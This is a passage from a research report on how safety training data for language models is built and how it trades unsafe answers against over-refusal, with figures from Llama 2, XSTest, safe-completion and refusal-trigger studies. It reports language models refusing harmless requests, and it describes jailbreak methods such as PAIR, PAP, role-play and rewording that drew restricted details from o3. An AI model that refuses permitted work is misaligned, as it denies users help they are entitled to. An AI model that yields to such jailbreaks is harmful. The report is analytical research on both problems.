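MSafeTemp multiplies the subjects of its seed prompts, whereas the older *Data Advisor* (2024) looks for subjects that are missing. It starts with a few prompts and has a language model keep a short list of the harms they cover. In each round, the model names a harm that isn't on the list, a generator writes prompts about it, and the model updates the list. For example, if the dataset covers violence and self-harm but not cyberbullying, the next prompts might ask how to spread rumours about someone online.

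The researchers used Data Advisor to generate 10,000 prompts, paired them with safe answers and trained three models with 7 billion parameters each. They compared the results with those from Self-Instruct, which writes new prompts by imitating existing ones without checking what the whole dataset covers. On CatQA, a set of 550 harmful questions, Self-Instruct raised the share of safe answers by 41.5 percentage points on average, and Data Advisor by 51.6. On another set, BeaverTails, the gains were 26.7 and 31.3 points.

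The largest advantage was in organised crime and terrorism, where Data Advisor reduced the rate of unsafe answers by a further 28 percentage points. The evidence for individual categories is limited, though, because CatQA has only 50 questions in each, so a gap of 20 percentage points is a difference of ten answers. The researchers also tested the models' general knowledge, but not whether they refused harmless requests.

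Data Advisor can also suggest harms that hardly need more safety training. By round 453, it had proposed "conceptual discombobulation" and generated a request for ways to challenge the foundations of someone's philosophical belief and cause confusion. Challenging beliefs is a normal part of teaching philosophy, so training a model to refuse that request could make it less useful without preventing any serious harm.

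Data Advisor examines the dataset without checking where the model fails, so a missing subject it identifies may be one the model already handles well. A developer could ask the generator for missing subjects, try a few prompts about each on the model, and add many more only where the model gives unsafe answers.

### Starting from written rules

In January 2025, Anthropic wrote a "constitution", a list of permitted and restricted kinds of content, and had a model generate examples of each. The rules about chemical weapons, for example, permit explaining the properties of household chemicals but not helping someone obtain restricted chemicals.

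A helpful-only model first wrote requests for every category in the rules, then harmful and harmless responses to them. Anthropic varied the text by translating it, rewording it and adding known jailbreaks. It also had a model invent new attacks, and added a separate pool of harmless requests and responses to reduce false alarms.

Anthropic used the data to train guard models, so the results are limited evidence of how a chatbot would learn from it. In automated tests using jailbreaks kept out of training, the guarded system refused more than 95% of attempts, compared with 14% without the guards. Refusals in ordinary Claude traffic rose by 0.38 percentage points. An earlier version had refused far more harmless requests.

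Generating examples from rules could make it easier to update training data when a policy changes. A developer who changes the rule about past mass attacks can edit the constitution and regenerate the affected examples, instead of searching for outdated ones by hand. The developer still has to write a rule that a model can apply consistently. This is probably easier for chemical weapons, the subject of Anthropic's tests, than for hate, where the same sentence might be a slur, a quotation or a joke between friends.

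Meta also added borderline examples for Llama Guard 3, including harmless prompts that models tend to reject. The guard wrongly flagged 4.0% of safe responses in Meta's English test, down from 8.1% for Llama Guard 2. In tests in other languages, false alarms fell in German and Thai but rose in French, Portuguese and Spanish. Meta changed more than the benign data between versions, so these results can't isolate the effect of that data, but they show why a developer should check false alarms in each language.

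### Microsoft's repeated rounds for Phi-3

Microsoft's 2024 report *Phi-3 Safety Post-Training* was an early published account of adding safety data in repeated rounds, which it called a "break-fix" cycle. The company started with public datasets and had GPT-4 rewrite some of the responses. After red-team reports, it added more examples and used them in supervised fine-tuning or preference optimisation, whichever worked better. Microsoft reports that repeated rounds reduced many more risks than a single round of training usually could.

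The red team imitated an ordinary user who asks for harmful content directly and a somewhat more skilled one who uses public jailbreaks or encoded text. It tested single requests and longer conversations, some of which GPT-4 conducted automatically. People checked the automatic scores and corrected any errors. The team chose its own harm categories, which did not always match those in the training data, so it could find problems that the data's creators had not thought of.

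Testers found that, after several rounds, the later Phi-3.5-MoE usually refused direct requests and resisted common jailbreaks in English, Chinese, Spanish and Dutch. But role-play over several messages could still draw sexual and violent content and hate speech from it in all four languages.

A model trained on newer safety data can still get worse in some categories. The *Phi-4 Technical Report* (2024) describes a mixture of public preference data and examples written at Microsoft. Compared with Phi-3-medium, Phi-4's rate of harmful results in Microsoft's jailbreak test fell from 11.1% to 7.3%. In a test of whether the model would continue harmful content about hate, self-harm, sex or violence, the rate rose from 1.0% to 3.6%. The models differ in many other ways, so the new safety data may not have caused the increase, but Microsoft would have missed it if it had tested only jailbreaks.

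### The people who read the examples

People have to read at least some of this material, which can be distressing. In January 2023, Time magazine reported that the outsourcing company Sama had paid workers in Kenya about $1.32 to $2 an hour after tax to label descriptions of violence and sexual abuse for OpenAI. OpenAI used the labels to help build a filter for toxic text. Workers told the magazine that the job had scarred them mentally. In December 2024, the Guardian reported that more than 140 former Facebook moderators in a Kenyan court case had been diagnosed with post-traumatic stress disorder. They had reviewed social media posts, including images and video, so their experience may differ from that of people who label only text.

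The ETH Zurich study of MSafeTemp treated exposure to disturbing text as its main risk. It accepted only people with relevant professional experience, excluded crowdworkers and did not pay participants. Participants saw a warning about the topics before they started, and could skip any prompt or stop at any time. The team limited each session to 40 prompts and about 30 minutes, and pointed participants to counselling services. These precautions are reasonable for a short study, but the study doesn't show how people would cope with the same work for eight hours a day.

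Synthetic data can greatly reduce the amount of harmful text that people read. MSafeTemp has more than two million prompts, including the HarmBench variants, and its volunteers made only 600 judgments. People are still exposed to some harmful text when they write or choose seed prompts, investigate failures and check the judge. This work could also be more intense if automatic filters handle the easy cases and leave people with the most disturbing ones.

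A better check of MSafeTemp's harmless labels would expose readers to little harmful content, because most of the prompts would be mild. If about 20% of the labels are wrong, a random sample of roughly 250 prompts labelled harmless per language would estimate the error rate to within five percentage points. Checking all 44 languages would mean reading about 11,000 prompts, which would take around 140 hours at the volunteers' pace, or twice that with two readers per prompt. The results would show whether a model like Olmo needs more harmless examples or better labels.

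## Experiments on adding safety examples and the rise in over-refusal

Researchers have tested how many checked safety examples to add by training several copies of one model, each with a different number. In small models, a few hundred examples were often enough to stop most unsafe answers to plain requests, and adding more made the models refuse many more harmless requests. The rise in over-refusal also depended heavily on the harmless examples in the training data.

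### Tests with increasing doses

In *Safety-Tuned LLaMAs*, Bianchi, Suzgun and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned Meta's LLaMA 7B model on 20,000 ordinary instructions plus between 100 and 2,000 safety examples. To make the safety examples, they had GPT-3.5 rewrite harmful questions from a red-teaming dataset as instructions and write safe responses, most of which were refusals. A copy trained without safety examples gave unsafe responses to 44 of the 50 malicious instructions they checked by hand.

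Harmfulness scores, which another model assigned, began to fall with only 100 safety examples and fell substantially with 500 to 1,000. But the model trained with 2,000, only about 9% of its training data, gave overcautious responses to more than half of 50 harmless prompts from an early version of XSTest. This problem did not show up on three general question-answering benchmarks, where scores changed by less than one percentage point, presumably because few of their questions sound dangerous.

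Models trained on safety examples phrased as questions ("How do I break into a house?") complied with harmful instructions ("Write a step-by-step guide to breaking into a house") more often than models trained on examples phrased as instructions. A developer who adds burglary examples in only one of these forms may leave the model more likely to comply with requests in the other.

*Llama 2* (2023), Meta's report on its next family of models, describes a much larger test. Meta used the same 900,000 or so examples of helpful behaviour each time and added 0%, 1%, 10%, 25%, 50% or 100% of about 100,000 safety examples. With more safety data, the average safety score rose and the worst responses gradually disappeared, while the average helpfulness score stayed about the same.

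However, the models refused harmless prompts more often as the amount of safety data increased. On 210 borderline prompts, which contain alarming words but ask for nothing dangerous, the over-refusal rate rose from 15% to 27%, or about 25 more refusals. On ordinary prompts it rose from 0.006% to 0.05%, or from one refusal to eight. Meta called false refusals rare overall, but that depends on what people ask. If one prompt in 20 were borderline, the overall rate with the most safety data would be about 1.4%.

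In one of Meta's examples, a user asked for "spicy" jokes for a comedy roast. The model trained with 10% of the safety data wrote one and added a caution. With 25%, it declined but then offered a few mild jokes. With 50%, it declined altogether.

Bianchi and colleagues suspected that their training data contained too few harmless requests that sounded dangerous. Meta later added such borderline examples to both supervised fine-tuning and DPO for its Llama 3 models. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports that they played a crucial part in keeping false refusals low. Meta also found that its 8-billion-parameter model needed a higher proportion of safety data than its 70-billion-parameter model to become similarly safe, so the right proportion may differ even between models in the same family.

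Kim and Kim (2026), in *Refuse without Refusal*, ran a dose test on newer models. They combined 1,024 ordinary instructions with harmful requests from Bianchi and colleagues' dataset, and in one version paired every harmful request with a flat refusal that gave no reason. These are the results for Llama-3.1-8B:

| Safety examples | Harmless XSTest prompts answered | Harmful compliance, AdvBench | Harmful compliance, MaliciousInstruct |
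|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 48% | 3% | 2% |
| 512 | 32% | 0% | 0% |
| 1,024 | 24% | 1% | 0% |
| 2,048 | 16% | 1% | 0% |

Beyond 512 examples, the model's results on the two harmful tests could barely improve, but the share of harmless prompts it answered halved again. More examples might still have helped against jailbreaks, which these two tests don't include. The judge model counted any answer with a disclaimer as a refusal, so the tested model gave some help more often than the table shows. The three other models that Kim and Kim tested also answered fewer harmless prompts as the number of safety examples rose, although Gemma-2-9B's share fell much less, from 50% to 40%.

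These experiments don't point to a single amount of safety data that avoids over-refusal. They used different models, refusals and test prompts, and safety data made up about 10% of Meta's largest mix but two thirds of Kim and Kim's.

### How XSTest and OR-Bench measure over-refusal

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) has 25 harmless prompts of each of ten types, including words with two meanings, figures of speech, historical events and violence in video games. It also has 200 harmful prompts, made by slightly editing the harmless ones. A model should explain how to "kill a Python process", which means stopping a computer program, but not how to "kill a person". A model that reacts only to the word "kill" will get one of the two wrong.

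The researchers sorted responses by hand into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, such as a lecture on the dangers of killing time followed by ways to do it at an airport. The largest Llama 2 chat model fully refused 38% of the harmless prompts and partially refused another 21.6%, so its over-refusal rate was 38%, or about 60% if partial refusals are counted. It fully refused 24 of the 25 prompts that mentioned a safe context, including one about killing someone in the game Call of Duty.

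Those results came from a model with Meta's original system prompt, the standing instructions that precede a conversation. Removing the prompt cut full refusals from 38% to 14% without any retraining, so a developer who changes the system prompt and the training data at the same time can't tell which one affected over-refusal.

XSTest is small enough for people to check every response, but a single prompt changes the score for its type by four percentage points. *OR-Bench* (2024) describes a way to produce far more prompts. The researchers generated 2,000 toxic requests in each of ten categories, including violence and hate, and removed duplicates. They rewrote each remaining request as five new prompts and used an automatic moderator to separate the harmless prompts from those that were still toxic.

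The benchmark also includes a harder set of about 1,000 prompts that several leading models had refused. Labelling errors may be more common in this set than in the full benchmark, because several models are more likely to refuse a prompt that is actually harmful.

### How harmless details become reasons to refuse

Röttger and colleagues suggested that a word like "killing" may appear mostly in harmful training requests, so a model learns to refuse whenever it sees the word. In *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026) argue that the problem extends to details that don't sound dangerous. In one of their examples, a user asks for help creating a fake testimonial video in which actors pose as real customers. The deception is harmful, but making a video, endorsing a product and the phrase "Can you help me" are not. Because training pairs the whole request with a refusal,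 the model may start refusing other requests that contain the same harmless parts, which Xue and colleagues call refusal triggers.

To isolate the triggers, the researchers had GPT-4o list the harmless events in each harmful training request and rewrite the request without the harm. A request about breaking into a filing cabinet to steal documents became one about opening the cabinet and retrieving the documents legally. If GPT-4o would not answer the new version, they tried again. They also made three more versions of each rewrite, each less similar than the last. The least similar version in the filing cabinet example asked only how to obtain documents safely from an office.

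They then fine-tuned an "uncensored" Llama 3 model, which seldom refused anything to begin with, to lower this quantity:

α × (loss on refusals of harmful requests) + (1 − α) × (loss on answers to harmless requests)

Supervised fine-tuning lowers the loss, and with α at 1, only the refusals count toward it. Before training, the model refused 3.6% of the harmless rewrites. After training with α at 1, it refused all of them, and 96% of the versions least similar to the harmful requests. With α at 0.2, it refused 71% of the rewrites but only 45% of the least similar versions. The model refused less often when prompts shared fewer details with the harmful requests, as the explanation predicts.

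Xue and colleagues also examined a Llama 2 model's hidden states, the numbers it computes internally while processing a prompt. Harmless prompts that the model refused had hidden states closer to those of the triggers than harmless prompts that it answered did. This fits their explanation, but it is only a correlation, and the refused prompts may also have been closer to the harmful requests themselves.

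A better test is whether answering requests that contain the triggers makes a model less likely to refuse them. Among the training requests that contain a given cue, the share with refusals is

P(refusal | cue) = harmful requests with the cue / all requests with the cue

Suppose the training data contains 200 harmful requests that mention an office, all paired with refusals. After adding 22,000 examples about recipes and grammar, the word "office" still predicts a refusal perfectly. Adding 200 harmless office requests with real answers lowers the share of office requests that are refused to 50%. The model then has to rely on other words, such as those about theft, to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

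Xue and colleagues compared 248 harmless examples built from the triggers with about 22,000 generic ones from Alpaca, a public set of ordinary instructions. The first four rows of the table show refusals of harmless prompts, and the last two show harmful compliance:

| Test | Before training | With generic examples | With matched examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| General chat (Koala) | 5% | 57% | 21% |
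| Benign counterparts (JailbreakBench) | 10% | 96% | 56% |
| School maths (GSM8K) | 0% | 96% | 1% |
| OR-Bench, hard set | 17% | 99.9% | 59% |
| Harmful requests (SORRY-Bench) | 86% | 1% | 8% |
| Harmful requests (HEx-PHI) | 85% | 0% | 2% |

The matched examples limited over-refusal much better, with a modest loss of safety. Xue and colleagues write that these examples brought refusals below the level before training, but their figures show that this model's refusals rose on every test of harmless prompts. It still refused more than half of the prompts in two of those tests.

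The results with generic data look suspiciously bad. A model trained on 22,000 ordinary answers should not refuse nearly every school maths problem. Bianchi and colleagues also mixed refusals with Alpaca instructions, and their models still answered general requests. Something in Xue and colleagues' set-up, perhaps the weighting or repetition of the refusals, probably let the refusals dominate the training, so generic examples may work better than they appear to in the table.

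In a more convincing comparison, the researchers built the harmless training examples from progressively less similar versions of the triggers. Refusals on Koala rose from 21% to 55% and then to 60%, about as high as with Alpaca. All three sets came from the same harmful requests and differed mainly in how many details they kept, which suggests that much of the benefit comes from the shared details rather than some peculiarity of Alpaca.

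Safety fell more when the researchers used reinforcement learning. The matched examples cut refusals on the hard OR-Bench set from 98% with generic data to 57%, but harmful compliance on SORRY-Bench rose from 8% to 25%. Some of that rise may be measurement error, because the researchers detected refusals by looking for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot". A safe answer without such a phrase would count as harmful compliance.

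A developer adding examples about burglary would do better to pair them with harmless requests in the same setting than to add many unrelated ones, such as requests for recipes. For example, a request for help getting into a neighbour's empty house could be paired with one from someone who has a key and has agreed to feed the neighbour's cat.

### Boundary pairs and the limits of a local repair

*Safety for Whom?* also created harmless examples from harmful ones, for a chatbot that should refuse political manipulation but answer factual questions about the same subjects. In one pair, the harmless prompt asks what role the Australian Border Force played in the country's 2020 refugee policy. The harmful one asks the model to argue that its enforcement was malicious and deserves condemnation. Many people would call the second request ordinary political argument, so the pair reflects the policy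 of one imagined deployment, not a general definition of harm.

The method is a form of self-distillation, in which a model trains on its own output. The researchers instructed Qwen3-8B to refuse the harmful prompts, kept the responses that a guard model recognised as refusals, and trained the model to give them without the instruction. For the harmless prompts, training penalised changes from the original model's predictions. At each token, the penalty was

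KL(p₀ ‖ p) = Σ p₀(y) log [p₀(y) / p(y)]

Here p₀(y) is the original model's probability for next token y, p(y) is the trained model's, and the sum covers all possible tokens. The penalty is zero when the two models make the same predictions, so the harmless examples keep the trained model's behaviour close to the original's.

The researchers compared several mixes. Besides the refusals, these could include general harmless prompts with another model's answers, nearly the same prompts with Qwen's own answers, and the harmless halves of boundary pairs. This table shows results after 12 passes through the training data, averaged over two runs for each trained mix:

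| Training data | Refusal of harmful political prompts | Unsafe answers, broader tests | Over-refusal, XSTest | Over-refusal, boundary pairs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 9% | 26% | 2% | – |
| Refusals only | 84% | 0.2% | 70% | 64% |
| Refusals and Qwen's own answers | 76% | 21% | 3% | 31% |
| Refusals, another model's answers and boundary examples | 75% | 19% | 9% | 2% |

When trained only on refusals, the model became extremely safe on the broader tests but over-refused so much on XSTest that it was nearly useless there. The other two mixes fixed most of the over-refusal but lost most of the broader safety gain. The most likely explanation is that the gain came largely from refusing anything that sounded sensitive. The comparison is imperfect because the refusals-only model was trained on a later set of refusals that included more of the difficult prompts.

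Longer training changed the model trained only on refusals very little, as it had reached similar rates after four passes through the data. In some mixes with harmless data, further training lowered over-refusal, but unsafe answers became more common. A developer who tracked only one of the two rates could easily stop training at the wrong point.

The effect of boundary examples is clearest in a matched comparison, where adding 5,000 of them to one training mix cut refusals of the harmless prompts in held-out pairs from 53.0% to 4.6%. Refusals of the harmful prompts fell only from 90.6% to 87.8%, and the rate of unsafe answers on the broader tests barely changed. But over-refusal on XSTest stayed at 13.2%. In a second model, a smaller relative of DeepSeek-R1, the same examples cut refusals of the harmless prompts from 82.0% to 28.7% but again did not reduce over-refusal on XSTest.

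The fix therefore worked only on the topics it covered. Training on factual questions about refugee policy did not make either model less likely to refuse a harmless question about killing a Python process. A developer who adds refusals about violence will probably also need to add harmless examples about violence, and good results on those won't guarantee that the model still answers harmless questions about drugs or hacking.

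The researchers tried to address such wider errors with 11,955 harmless prompts that sound dangerous, such as ones about attacks in an election campaign or morphine in a chemistry course. These "FakeHarm" examples sharply reduced over-refusal on XSTest. Their effect on safety is unclear because *Safety for Whom?* reports in its text that unsafe answers also fell, but in a chart caption that they rose from near zero. The caption is more plausible, since a rate near zero can hardly fall.

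Small differences between the mixes may be due to chance. When the researchers repeated training with a different random seed, XSTest over-refusal changed by up to eight percentage points, more than the gap between 3% and 9% in the table. The fall from 53.0% to 4.6% is far too large to be due to chance. But the held-out pairs came from the same generator as the training pairs, and the researchers had not finished checking for near-duplicates, so the model may do worse on questions from real users.

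These results concern political persuasion, and a boundary about crime or violence may be easier or harder to learn. Reducing one error also does not necessarily increase the other. Training on MSafeTemp reduced both in two models, and the 21-model audit found almost no correlation between them.

### What a small rise in over-refusal costs

Adding safety examples can cause many more needless refusals than it prevents unsafe answers, even when the change in rates looks favorable. Suppose a chatbot has 1,000,000 conversations about sensitive subjects, and 1% of them contain a harmful request. New safety examples lower its harmful compliance rate from 10% to 5% but raise its over-refusal rate from 2% to 4%. The chatbot would then give 500 fewer unsafe answers but refuse 19,800 more harmless requests.

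| | Before | After | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsafe answers in 10,000 harmful conversations | 1,000 | 500 | −500 |
| Needless refusals in 990,000 harmless conversations | 19,800 | 39,600 | +19,800 |

The developer has added about 40 needless refusals for each unsafe answer it prevented. A test set can easily hide this ratio. With XSTest's mix of 200 harmful and 250 harmless prompts, the same changes in error rates would produce ten fewer unsafe answers and only five more needless refusals.

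If h is the harmful share of conversations, the change is worthwhile when

harm of an unsafe answer / cost of a needless refusal > [(1 − h) × rise in over-refusal] / [h × fall in harmful compliance]

In the example, the right-hand side is 39.6, so preventing an average unsafe answer has to be worth more than about 40 needless refusals. This threshold would fall to 3.6 if 10% of the conversations were harmful and rise to about 400 if only 0.1% were. Developers therefore need to estimate how common harmful requests are in each category, as well as the two error rates.

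The left-hand side varies even more, because the harms prevented differ so much in severity. A demeaning joke can hurt people, but refusing 40 comedians or teachers to prevent one may do more harm than good. Refusing 40 history questions would be easily justified if it prevented a bombing.

But most unsafe answers about bombings don't lead to a bombing. Suppose, for illustration, that all 500 prevented answers concerned mass violence and that one in 100,000 would have led to an attack that would not otherwise have happened. The new training would then prevent one attack for roughly every four million needless refusals. If such an attack killed 40 people, that would be about 100,000 needless refusals per life saved. Many people would accept that tradeoff, but nobody knows the real probability, and if it were a thousand times lower, the policy would be much harder to defend.

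The case for accepting more refusals about mass violence is that an attack does severe and irreversible harm, while a student who gets a needless refusal can usually rephrase the question or look elsewhere. Röttger and colleagues argue that over-refusal makes a model less helpful but "does not obviously cause harm itself". They think it may be worth refusing a request about staging a massacre for a television show if this stops people from using fiction to get real instructions.

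One argument against stricter refusals is that most people who ask about mass violence are harmless, and many will give up when refused. Determined attackers can rephrase their requests, as GAO's testers did when they got around the safeguards of four chatbots. Some needless refusals may also do harm. If a teacher asks whether a pupil's drawings and remarks are warning signs of a shooting, a refusal could delay a call for help.

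Another practical objection is that the extra refusals may spread beyond the subject of the training examples. After training only on refusals of harmful political requests, Qwen refused most of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which have little to do with politics. A developer willing to accept more refusals about bombs may also get more refusals about video games, fishing and dead batteries.

The severity of the possible harm is a good reason to tolerate more refusals of requests for operational help, such as choosing targets or building weapons, but a much weaker reason to refuse questions about the history, prevention or portrayal of violence. A developer might accept an over-refusal rate of 4% on questions about explosives but only 1% on crime fiction, and it would have to measure the two separately to know whether its training had met those limits.

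## Experiments on what the added examples should teach the model to answer

Most of the models that became overcautious in these experiments had learned from refusals. A developer can keep the same harmful prompts and change the responses. Suppose a user asks how the burglars got into the Hatton Garden vault in London in 2015. The developer could pair that question with any of these:

| Response | Example |
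|---|---|
| Flat refusal | "I'm sorry, but I can't help with that." |
| Safe completion | "They climbed down a lift shaft over the Easter weekend and drilled through the vault's concrete wall. I'll leave out how they dealt with the alarm, but I can explain how the police caught them." |
| Reasoning from a written rule | "The rule allows a broad account of well-known crimes but not instructions that make a burglary easier. This is a famous case, so I can say what happened without the technical details." The answer follows. |

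The flat refusal is a poor training target here because the question is harmless. The other two may lead to the same answer, but the written rule also trains the model to explain why it should give that answer.

### How OpenAI rewards a safe completion

OpenAI moved away from flat refusals when it trained GPT-5. In *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025) illustrate the problem with such refusals using o3, an earlier OpenAI reasoning model (one that works through a request in writing before it answers). o3 gave full specifications for igniting fireworks material from a distance when the question read like an engineering exercise, but refused when the question asked for the same details in blunter words. o3 had been trained to judge the user's apparent intent, so rewording the question was enough to get the details. Requests like this are called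 dual-use because the answer could serve a legitimate or harmful purpose.

Safe-completion training starts with supervised fine-tuning. OpenAI gives a model each request with the written policy for that request's harm category, and the model reasons about the policy before it responds. It can answer directly, give high-level help that stays within the policy, or refuse with a reason and alternatives. A judge model removes unsafe answers. OpenAI then trains on the reasoning and the answer but leaves the policy out of the request, so the model has to learn to apply the rules from memory.

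In the reinforcement learning that follows, two scorers rate each response, and the reward is

r = h × s

Here h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. Helpfulness is high if the response does what the user asked or offers a good alternative. Safety is 1 for a response within the policy, 0 for a severe violation and somewhere in between for a borderline one. These invented scores are for a question about how car thieves work:

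| Response | h | s | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Step-by-step instructions | 1.0 | 0.0 | 0.00 |
| Flat refusal | 0.1 | 1.0 | 0.10 |
| Broad overview with advice for car owners | 0.6 | 1.0 | 0.60 |
| Overview with slightly too much detail | 0.9 | 0.7 | 0.63 |

Yuan and colleagues describe safety as a constraint, but the last row shows that extra helpfulness can outweigh a small violation. This happens whenever s exceeds the ratio of the compliant response's helpfulness to the violating response's, and that ratio is 0.67 here. A developer who wants a firm limit could give every violation a reward of zero, but the model would get no credit for making a dangerous answer less dangerous.

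OpenAI also changed its policy on illicit behaviour. Under the old policy, models had to refuse requests for advice on wrongdoing and requests that closely resembled them. The test is now whether the response would make a harmful act materially easier, and models may give a broad overview of car thieves' common methods.

### The comparison with refusal training

To isolate the effect of the method, Yuan and colleagues trained two versions of a model similar to o4-mini, one with refusal training and one with safe completions. They kept the architecture, the amount of safety training and the rest of the data the same. They also compared o3 with GPT-5 Thinking, the reasoning version of GPT-5, but those models differ in many other ways.

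They tested the models on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT conversations, two thirds of them about illicit behaviour and about 14% about hate. A model classified the intent behind each prompt. The table gives the changes in safety in words, because the study shows the results for each category only in charts:

| Category and intent | Safe completion against refusal, controlled pair | GPT-5 Thinking against o3 |
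|---|---|---|
| Illicit, benign | Little change | Safer |
| Illicit, dual-use | Clearly safer | Much safer |
| Illicit, malicious | Slightly less safe | Much safer |
| Hate, benign | Little change | Safer |
| Hate, dual-use | No large gain reported | Safer |
| Hate, malicious | Clearly safer | Much safer |

Across all categories, GPT-5 Thinking's safety score was 9 percentage points higher than o3's on dual-use prompts and 10 points higher on malicious ones. In the controlled pair, safety improved on dual-use prompts but stayed about level on malicious ones overall. Much of GPT-5 Thinking's gain on malicious prompts therefore probably came from something other than safe completions.

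Helpfulness rose for every kind of intent. In the controlled pair, it rose by more than one point on a four-point scale for malicious prompts. However, the scale gives a flat refusal 1 point, general safety advice 2 and a useful alternative 3, so a model that stops giving flat refusals will score higher almost automatically. The gains were small but statistically significant on benign and dual-use prompts, where a better answer matters more to users.

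The remaining failures also became less serious. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, 14.7% of GPT-5 Thinking's unsafe answers posed a moderate or high risk of harm, compared with 42.7% of o3's. The controlled pair showed the same shift on the main set of prompts, and Yuan and colleagues think its extra failures on malicious illicit prompts were probably mild. A model can fail more often and still do less harm if, for example, unsafe answers rise from 50 to 55 per 1,000 but the serious share falls from 40% to 20%, which would cut serious failures from 20 to 11 per 1,000.

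Outside reviewers then compared the two models' answers to 2,000 prompts about illicit behaviour, without seeing OpenAI's policy. They rated 90% of the safe-completion model's answers safe, against 87% for the matching refusal-trained model, and rated a third fewer clearly unsafe. They found the safe-completion model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the refusal-trained model's in 30%. These ratings are the best evidence that the method works for criminal planning, but OpenAI was testing its own method, and other researchers can't repeat the test because the prompts are private.

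The results for hate are less consistent. In the *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), OpenAI credits safe completions for significant improvements in how the faster GPT-5 model handles both violent and non-violent illicit behaviour. But that model did significantly worse than GPT-4o on threatening hate, and OpenAI promised to work on it. Safe completions may not have caused the decline, since GPT-4o and GPT-5 differ in many ways. Still, developers shouldn't assume that a method that helps with questions about crime will also fix a weakness on hate.

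OpenAI kept the approach for at least several months. Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes GPT-5.2's safety measures as largely the same as GPT-5's. It is harder to tell how closely newer models follow the original method. OpenAI reports a "safe completion rate" for GPT-6 Astra, which suggests that safe completion is still the aim, but a flat refusal also counts as a pass.

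### Teaching rules and worked cases

Safe-completion training grew out of deliberative alignment, a method OpenAI published in 2024 and used for its o1 and o3 models. In deliberative alignment, a model first reasons about a written policy and then learns to do so without seeing it. Under that method, the model decided only whether to comply or refuse. Yuan and colleagues give an example of this reasoning in which a user asks about paying for gum and walking out with earbuds in their bag. The model recognizes a request for help with theft, which the policy prohibits, so it declines, mentions the legal consequences and suggests saving up for the earbuds.

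Rules can be too blunt for unusual requests. In *Reasoning over Precedents Alongside Statutes*, Jin, Wu and colleagues (2026) imagine an instructor who wants students to attack a simple website built for the class. A model with a rule against writing cyberattacks would probably refuse to help. Jin and colleagues propose giving the model a short general rule and some worked cases, much as courts use precedents to apply a statute.

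They fine-tuned Llama-3-8B and a small reasoning model, Deepthought-8B, on 500 harmful requests paired with different responses. The table shows harmful compliance rates on plain requests and under two jailbreak methods. In PAIR, an attacking model keeps rewriting the request, and in PAP, the request comes with a misleading justification.

| Training responses | Llama: plain | Llama: PAIR | Llama: PAP | Deepthought: plain | Deepthought: PAIR | Deepthought: PAP |
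|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No added training | 0.6% | 44.4% | 19.4% | 6.2% | 84.0% | 48.7% |
| Flat refusals | 0.0% | 37.1% | 9.0% | 0.0% | 51.4% | 6.1% |
| Long rules | 1.8% | 38.0% | 15.0% | 2.9% | 79.9% | 39.7% |
| Short rule and cases | 0.3% | 30.5% | 12.2% | 0.3% | 78.6% | 31.1% |

Worked cases beat long rules in every column, though sometimes only slightly. Flat refusals were safest in five of the six columns, but they made the models much less helpful on XSTest's harmless prompts. Worked cases also made the models somewhat less helpful, raising Llama's over-refusal rate from 12.0% to 14.8% and Deepthought's from 11.2% to 13.4%.

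Jin and colleagues then replaced fine-tuning with reinforcement learning, using 500 harmful requests. A model lost a point for complying, got nothing for a refusal without reasoning and gained a point for a refusal with reasoning. A penalty kept it close to the original model. Both errors fell:

| Model | Harmful compliance under PAIR | Over-refusal, XSTest |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B | 44.4% → 20.4% | 12.0% → 10.9% |
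| Deepthought-8B | 84.0% → 76.2% | 11.2% → 8.8% |

The drop in over-refusal is about three prompts out of 250 for Llama and about six for Deepthought. The reward doesn't penalize over-refusal, so a model that refused everything and added a sentence of reasoning would get the maximum reward. The penalty for moving away from the original model presumably prevented that. Jin and colleagues also didn't run the same reinforcement learning with long rules, so the gains may come more from the training method than from the cases.

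Jin and colleagues' evidence that long rules fail on new cases is also limited. In a separate experiment, they put the rules or cases in the prompt without training the models. Llama-3-8B complied with 78% of PAIR requests when given long rules and 72% when given cases, far more than the 44% it complied with when given neither. Deepthought's rate fell from 84% to 56% with rules and 48% with cases, perhaps because it was better at reasoning about them. The researchers suggest that long rules make models focus on the harms listed and miss others. They illustrate this with sample responses, but a proper test would compare failure rates on harms that the rules name and harms that they omit.

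### Reflecting before a refusal

Adding a short reflection before a refusal can change what a model learns. Si, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *THINK BEFORE REFUSAL*, fine-tuned 15 models on 1,800 ordinary instructions and 200 harmful requests. In one version of the data, a refusal immediately followed each harmful request. In the others, a short reflection on the request came before the refusal, written by GPT-4 in one set and by the model itself in another.

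Llama-2-70B refused 36% of XSTest's harmless prompts without reflections and 4% with GPT-4's reflections, even though this change added no harmless examples. Its harmful compliance rates on two tests stayed at 0% and 1%. Reflections that the models wrote themselves helped less. They raised Gemma-2-9B's harmful compliance rate on one test from 7% to 10%, while GPT-4's reflections lowered it to 3%.

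A developer who adds reflections should probably add them to all the safety examples. When only half of the examples had them, Llama-2-7B answered a question about killing a Python process by first advising against it and then suggesting a restart. In an analysis of only five prompts, reflection also made refusals depend less on words such as "kill", which fits the idea of refusal triggers.

The tests for these models used plain harmful requests, so they don't show whether reflection helps against jailbreaks. Si and colleagues also evaluated each model's best-performing checkpoint, so their results may be somewhat better than a developer would get in practice.

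*Beyond Refusal Patterns* (2026) supports the same conclusion. It trained models to act as a helpful but safe assistant instead of copying refusals. After this training, Llama-3.1-8B fully answered 54% of harmless XSTest prompts, compared with 30% after ordinary fine-tuning on safety data, though that still left nearly half without a full answer.

### Whether a partial answer still helps a criminal

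Someone planning a burglary may not need step-by-step instructions. A general account of which buildings have weak security could be enough. Uppaal, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *OpenSafeIntent*, tested this concern on 20 models, using 115 tasks that each came in a benign, a dual-use and a malicious version. They sorted the answers to dual-use prompts by the kind of help given:

| Kind of answer | Share of answers | Unsafe |
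|---|---|---|
| High-level answer to the original question | 22% | 58% |
| Concrete help with a safer version of the task | 54% | 19% |
| Direct answer | 22% | 52% |

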